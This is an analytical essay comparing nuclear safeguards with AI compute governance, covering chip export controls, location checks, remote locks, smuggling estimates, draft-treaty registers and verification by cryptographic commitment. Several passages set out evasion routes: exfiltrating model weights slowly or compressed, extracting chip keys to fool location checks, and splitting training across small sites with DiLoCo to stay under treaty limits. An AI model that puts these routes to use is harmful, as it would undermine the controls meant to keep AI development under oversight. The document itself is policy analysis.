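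The formula covers only the final training run. Before that run starts, the host needs working code, training data and engineers who can keep a very large cluster running. Developers normally run many smaller experiments first and train the model further afterwards to make it useful. A host with no experience could spend longer on these tasks than on the final run. The supplier would presumably also stop sending software updates and spare parts.

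Other omissions make the training time look too long. Newer chips are faster than the H100, and developers can speed up training by using less precise numbers. The host might also find a partly trained model on the machines and continue training it.

An open-weight model offers a similar shortcut, because somebody else has already done most of its training. If, for illustration, the host could give such a model a dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute in the example, 100,000 H100s would finish in about 15 days. For uranium, the formula gives the amount of work left at any level of enrichment, but nobody can calculate how much more training a model needs before it becomes dangerous.

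### Breakout with weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

This figure excludes the break-in, which could take a state's hackers months or years. It also applies only if the owner lets data leave at full speed. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same file would take more than nine days, and at 1 megabit a second it would take about three months. The limit would have to cover every connection and portable drive. A thief could also halve the time by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. If the file is encrypted, the thief also needs the key.

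A thief who has the weights needs little more than chips to run the model, and two ordinary servers may be enough for one copy. A supplier that sees a host seize a large cluster may have months to impose sanctions or negotiate before the host has a new model. If weights are stolen, the supplier can respond only after the thief has the finished model.

### Why chip limits wear out

Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes as much separative work today as it did in 1970, when Urenco's partners signed their treaty. Better centrifuges do the work faster but do not reduce the amount needed. In AI, by contrast, the computation needed for a given result falls as developers find better methods.

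Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. A developer that spends i dollars gets b = f_h(i) operations, which produce a model with performance p = f_a(b). Cheaper hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the same money buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. The same improvements also lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance, so more people can reach it, which they call the access effect.

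The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

For language models, Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed, close to Egan's eight. If hardware prices also halve every 24 months, the total cost halves every

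1 / (1/8.4 + 1/24) ≈ 6.2 months.

That would make training about 800 times cheaper in five years, close to the factor of 1,000 that Kembery takes from another report. But the 8.4-month figure has a confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months, so training could become anywhere from about 140 to 14,000 times cheaper. These rates also describe models built before 2024, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since.

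If compute needs keep halving every 8.4 months, two years of progress would reduce the 146-day training run to about 20 days on the same chips. The 750 H100-equivalents that a Chinese customer can now rent without a licence would do work that takes more than 5,000 today. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year. A regulator could lower the limit at each review, but it would then apply to more and more ordinary businesses.

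Some worrying models take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed could do that in three days. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but similar specialised models could help someone design a biological weapon, and a limit on large clusters would not prevent their training.

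Open-weight models weaken the limits further, because their users do not have to train anything from scratch. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. The gap between open and closed models varies by ability. The Blueprint gives one figure of three months and another of more than six months, and closed models may be further ahead in the ability that matters for security.

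With a gap of that size, seizing a data centre to copy an existing frontier model may be pointless. A host with 100,000 H100s would need about five months for the training run in the example. By then, somebody might have published a comparable model that the host could download without breaking its agreement. AI Frontiers concludes that governments have less reason to stockpile chips if open models are good enough for most business and military uses. The supplier then loses some of its leverage even if no chips are smuggled.

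If governments stopped developers from publishing weights, as the Blueprint expects, chips would become much more important again, though the models already published would remain available.

### The frontier moves too

Supporters of compute controls answer that the leaders also benefit from better methods. When a smaller developer can afford to train a model as good as last year's best, a large one can use the same improvements to train a better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore think the largest investors will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. The leaders have also increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

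The lead gives defenders time to repair flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. On this view, a chip control that only delays other countries can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay. Sastry and colleagues make a similar case for using large, controllable clusters to prepare for threats from smaller ones.

This reply has two limits. The first is that performance on some tasks can barely improve any further. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so today's leading developers have almost no advantage there. If a dangerous ability levels off in the same way, smaller developers will eventually catch up, however much the leaders spend.

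A better model also does not always provide a defence against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxin designed with one protein model, for which a better protein model might not find a cure. Progress at the frontier is therefore less reassuring about biological weapons than about cyberattacks, where a defender can often repair the flaw, although somebody still has to install the repair.

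### On-chip location checks

Export officials have few ways to follow a chip after it leaves the supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security has so little money and staff that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The proposed Chip Security Act includes a tracking requirement that is meant to help.

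One method estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres and so cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip appear further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it appear closer, because that would require a faster signal.

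The check fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server. The attack on confidential computing that researchers demonstrated in October 2025 suggests that a determined owner might be able to do this with some hardware. A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a data centre with no outside connection, so a missing response is a reason to send an inspector but not proof of smuggling.

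The basic method seems workable. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated it on H100s, though she supports the bill and wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account, and Foster said the company never put it in writing.

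The bill does not necessarily require such signals. A House committee approved a version in March by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site and declarations by companies. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could move smuggled chips in or out beforehand. Her point does not depend on legal expertise, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

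The committee's version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and then only as far as is practicable. If Congress passed it in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. On the morning of 3 December, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The last committee chairman agreed later that day, so the odds are probably better now. Congress has passed the annual defence bill, which is to carry the chip measures, every year for half a century, Eastland reports.

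### Remote locks

Remote locks are much further from use. The passages Rehman quotes require a way to detect diverted chips but not a way to switch them off. In August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible kill switches in its chips, the company said they had none and should not have any.

A lock could work like a prepaid meter. The maker would build a tamper-resistant counter into the chip and issue signed licences, each good for a certain period or amount of computation. Without a new licence, the chip would slow down or stop. The licence could arrive as a small file, so the chip would not need a permanent internet connection. The owner would have to return to the supplier regularly for new licences, as with the expiring keys for a locked model.

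Sastry and colleagues describe several hardware controls as ideas for exploration, including remote enforcement and a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Under such a limit, a partner could run finished models but could not easily combine its chips to train a large one. Training methods such as DiLoCo, which need much less communication, would weaken that limit. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. If the partner held one of the keys, neither it nor any government could start such a run alone.

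Partners have good reasons to dislike a lock, since Washington could stop their chips as suddenly as it cut off Claude. A hacker who stole the signing keys might also be able to stop them. Some customers would probably buy Chinese chips instead, even if they were slower.

A lock would also come too late for chips already abroad. Makers can add some location checks through software, but a lock that resists an owner with a well-equipped laboratory has to be designed into the chip. Only future generations could have one, and the owners of existing chips could keep using them until they failed.

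## Detection: hidden enrichment, hidden clusters and copied weights compared

Suppliers cannot remotely lock chips that are already abroad, so they can respond to a broken promise only after someone detects it. AI has no international equivalent of the IAEA, which has decades of experience detecting nuclear violations. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

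### Accounting for nuclear material

Inspectors start with bookkeeping, which the IAEA described in 2014 as the core of its safeguards. For each plant and period, they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurements are never perfect, so even a plant that diverts nothing shows a small difference. To decide how much matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the current values, which include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

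To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing the loss of a quantity M, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors need a material balance with a standard error of no more than about M / 3.3. For a significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kilograms, that is 2.4 kilograms. But a large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms a year, and a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. A yearly balance therefore can't rule out a diversion from such a plant. Inspectors also draw up balances more often, seal containers and install cameras, so that a thief would have to break a seal or avoid being filmed as well.

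Some critics think the significant quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Inspectors at a large plant would then be looking for the loss of one kilogram of plutonium.

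Inspectors also have to find a diversion in time. An IAEA glossary reproduced by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, defines "detection time" as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran could probably have enriched a bomb's worth of its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade in less than a week, so monthly checks would have been far too infrequent. Inspectors were visiting its plants more often.

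### Swipes, and the plants nobody declared

Accounting covers only the material that a state declares, so inspectors look for undeclared material by collecting dust. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth 10 centimetres square, and a laboratory can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. The IAEA says single particles can show how enriched the uranium is, how old it is and whether it has been in a reactor. It traces the method to the 1990s, when inspectors in Iraq wiped objects from a bombed nuclear site with cotton towels because they could not take normal samples.

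In January 2023, swipe samples from Iran's Fordow plant contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that Iran said it was producing. Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations", according to Dawn's *Iran has enriched uranium to nearly bomb grade*. A few particles can't show whether that was true, but finding them forced Iran to give an explanation.

Swipes work only if inspectors know where to go, and Iran initially kept both of its main enrichment plants secret. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors visited the next February and found a centrifuge plant under construction. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed the other plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently after learning that Western intelligence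 services knew. Accounting could not have exposed either plant, because neither had yet received any uranium.

Uranium dust was hard to remove from a site that inspectors knew about. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found highly enriched uranium. Most of it had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. This supported Iran's claim that it had not enriched the uranium itself, but it also helped confirm Iran's dealings with Khan's network. Inspectors later found man-made uranium particles at three other places that Iran had not declared, according to the IAEA (2022).

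A government can also shut inspectors out, as Iran did after the 2025 strikes. The IAEA could no longer confirm how much enriched uranium the damaged sites held or where it was, according to Particle.news' *IAEA Says It Cannot Verify Iran’s Enrichment*. Other governments at least knew that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium, and roughly how much there was.

### Thirty kilowatts and 150 megawatts

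Centrifuges are easy to hide partly because they use so little electricity. A modern plant needs roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, so a plant that did this once a year would draw an average of

5,400 × 50 / 8,760 ≈ 31 kilowatts,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A dozen electric kettles draw about as much. Iran's first centrifuges were less efficient, and a plant also needs pumps and ventilation, but even five times the power would be only about 150 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. Eurodif's diffusion method used nearly fifty times as much energy per SWU as modern centrifuges, so enrichment became much harder to spot when the industry changed methods.

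AI clusters use far more power. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 150 megawatts, roughly 5,000 times as much as the centrifuge plant.

The power load of a large AI cluster is hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have large buildings, electrical substations and a heat signature that satellites can detect. A government could bury the power lines, but satellite images would show the digging. It could also put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too.

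Finding a cluster doesn't reveal what it is doing, though. A secret centrifuge plant is suspicious, whereas a large data centre is an ordinary business. The same chips could be used to answer customers' questions, train a model to read X-rays or train one to attack power grids. The two kinds of training differ in their code and data, which nobody can see from outside, and a data centre leaves no dust that shows what it has trained. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that governments can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation. Spies and hackers may find out about particular projects, but they can't steadily track everything a rival's data centres do.

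### How many chips are missing

Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Outsiders also have a fair idea of how many exist. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates Nvidia's sales from Nvidia's revenue and prices and compares the result with the company's own figures. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation by October 2025.

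It is much less clear where they all went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling to China, puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch made two separate estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About 90 per cent of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company. They allege that most of the servers went on to China, but give a figure only for the $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. Megaspeed,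 a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case has led to a conviction.

Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that known cases make up about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption is reasonable, but it affects the estimate more than anything else does, and no one has measured the real detection rate for chip smuggling.

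For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. This method comes from researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that also published Egan's report. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS (2025) describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2025) therefore gives a wide range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

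| Estimate | Period | Middle figure, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch, from missing chips | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch, from sales in China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

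The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for its second estimate. Even if Epoch's range is right, its ends are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000 each.

Inspections have not solved the problem. One order of 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch counts the chips as smuggled. Smugglers who expect a visit have also copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines, according to a news report that the analyst Gregory Allen cited in testimony to Congress.

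Satellites are little help in finding smuggled chips. Running 660,000 H100s would take about a gigawatt, but the chips are probably spread among many Chinese data centres, where they look no different from legal ones. Selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, so the local police have no reason to look for them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to require sellers to identify their customers, because otherwise it cannot know how China is using the chips.

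### Registers and inspectors

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter system. They fear that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to its development. They acknowledge that governments are not ready to agree to this. But their draft treaty is one of the few detailed plans for tracking chips, and a less ambitious agreement could use parts of it.

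Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Within 120 days, each government would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every such cluster, and would update the list at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

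The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could see the code and the data. The inspectors could then establish what a declared cluster is training, which satellites can't do. An undeclared cluster would be illegal whatever it was doing, so inspectors would only have to find it. The American plan of 1946 took the same approach to enrichment plants.

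Large hidden clusters would be found quickly. The table combines figures from Scher and colleagues with a rough estimate of power use. The training times assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the examples in earlier sections.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Value of satellites to foreign inspectors | Expected registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
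| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 1.2 days | High | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 12 days | Some | Day 10 |
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 117 days | None | Day 100 |
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 2 years | None | Year 2 |

The cluster at the bottom of the table uses less power than a centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of material a year. To find it, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informers and the black market, as they would with a small enrichment plant. Scher and colleagues expect registration of the smallest clusters to take until the second year, although their treaty text allows only 120 days.

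Better training methods would weaken this limit over time, as they would the American limit on rented chips. If training efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after another. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban much AI research as well, but that ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips and would stop a lot of harmless work.

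### Records of what the chips did

Harack and colleagues want to let a government prove what its chips have been doing without giving away its secrets. Their proposal relies on a "cryptographic commitment", which works like a sealed envelope. While a data centre is working, its equipment calculates

c = H(x, r),

where x is the code and data in use, r is a random number, and H is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. The government hands over only c. Nobody can work out x from c, and the government cannot later find a different x that gives the same c.

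When inspectors want to check a piece of work, the government reveals x inside a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. A computer there confirms that x matches c, runs a test both sides agreed on, and reports only whether the work complied with the rules, so the inspectors never see the code.

The commitment has to come from equipment that both sides trust. One option is to use the confidential computing features of recent AI chips, but researchers have already broken this kind of protection with cheap equipment and physical access to a server. The other is to install hardware in the data centre's network that records all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to design and build, though they say the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown. With either option, inspectors would have to check the machines and keep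 monitoring them, because a commitment proves nothing about a chip that is not connected to the system.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, suggests a simpler first step, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run and the company providing the chips would check for the notice before granting access. The brief also describes tamper-detecting meters for power use and network traffic, which could show that a cluster's activity had changed but not what it was computing. It reports that expert opinion on building checks into the chips themselves ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

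| Measure | What it could show | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International chip register | Who has large clusters | None; manufacturers have sales records |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated on H100s; a bill is before Congress |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Visits to some buyers; no international inspectors |
| Power and network meters | Changes in activity | Proposal |
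| Commitments from AI chips | Which code and data the chips used | Some chips have the basic features; no known use between rival states |
| Commitments from network hardware | The same | Needs more research |
| Neutral data centre | Whether the work followed the rules | Proposal |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) is similarly cautious, saying that several research problems still need significant progress. These assessments are not entirely independent, because Baker, Harack and Scher all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief, and Scher also contributed to the Oxford report.

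Any such system would also have to grow fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Many small sites instead of one

A developer that wants to avoid attention could divide its chips among several buildings and use a method such as DiLoCo, which lets distant sites train one model with little communication. Harack and colleagues assume that this will work almost as well as training in one place, so they think any agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

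Scher and colleagues try to prevent it through their definition of a cluster. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they work together, or if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second. A site also counts as a cluster if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, as much as 16 H100s.

The speed limit would not stop DiLoCo, which could train a 400-billion-weight model across sites linked at about 13 gigabits a second. The memory limit is more useful because each site in a DiLoCo run needs a whole copy of the model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site just under the limit could train a model of at most about 80 billion weights.

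That would still allow a good deal of cheating. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, ten times the draft's limit, if splitting the work didn't reduce efficiency. This would be enough to train a model with 80 billion weights on about 21 trillion tokens. The chips would cost around $10 million at 2025 prices, and each site would use about 24 kilowatts. The project would break the rules because the sites would be working together, but satellites and power meters probably wouldn't reveal it.

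Inspectors could still notice the purchase of 320 chips, or hear about the project from someone who worked on it. A bigger project would involve more purchases and more people. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about a thousand such sites, and it would be hard to keep everyone quiet.

### Copies that leave nothing missing

Copying leaves the original in place, so nuclear accounting could not reveal that Khan had copied Urenco's drawings, and an inspector counting files would not notice copied weights either.

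Copying the weights may show up in the owner's records as an unusual login or a sudden rise in outgoing data. But a patient thief can send the weights out slowly, and an employee may be able to delete the records or carry the weights out on a drive. When a partner has the weights legitimately, the records that would show a second copy belong to the partner, which cannot prove that it has not made one.

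Running the copy also reveals little. Since 13 H100s can hold a trillion-weight model, even the draft treaty would let someone run one on an unregistered machine. Scher and colleagues accept this gap. They want to stop dangerous models from being trained, and they say controlling the use of finished models would require more intrusive measures. Removing a model's safeguards also takes far less computing than their limits would allow.

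The owner is most likely to discover the theft if the thief does something public. Meta learned that LLaMA had leaked because somebody posted a link to it. If a thief offers the model to customers, the owner can ask it questions and may recognise the answers. The owner can't do this if an intelligence agency runs the model on a closed network, and would then need a spy or an informer. Even then, the people who receive a warning may not act on it, as the photographer Frits Veerman found when he reported Khan.

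### Which arrangements can outsiders observe?

Chips in a partner country are the easiest to observe. Satellites can find a large site such as the Abu Dhabi campus, and inspectors could count the chips if the agreement allowed them access. They would still need the operator's records to know what the tenants were doing.

Rented computing is much harder to track because the customer receives no equipment. The company that owns the chips knows who pays and how much computing they use, but the customer may be a front for someone else. The supplier's government sees only what that company reports.

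With hosted access, the model's owner can see every request, so it knows more about how the model is used than a nuclear inspector knows about how a state uses its uranium. Anthropic noticed the alleged distillation campaigns from such requests. The partner's government and the owner's competitors can see almost none of the requests, so they have to rely on the owner's account, as they did in Anthropic's case.

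The owner knows when it hands over a copy of the weights, but may learn nothing about how the partner uses it afterwards. A locked copy could send the owner usage reports if it stayed connected, but partners want such copies mainly so that nobody else can see their requests.

Harack and colleagues think a project that pools resources is already quite verifiable, because its members work in the same institution and can see how it uses their contributions. This applies to the shared machines and money, but not to a member that secretly copies the weights and works on them at home. If the training is spread over several countries, each may already have a complete copy.
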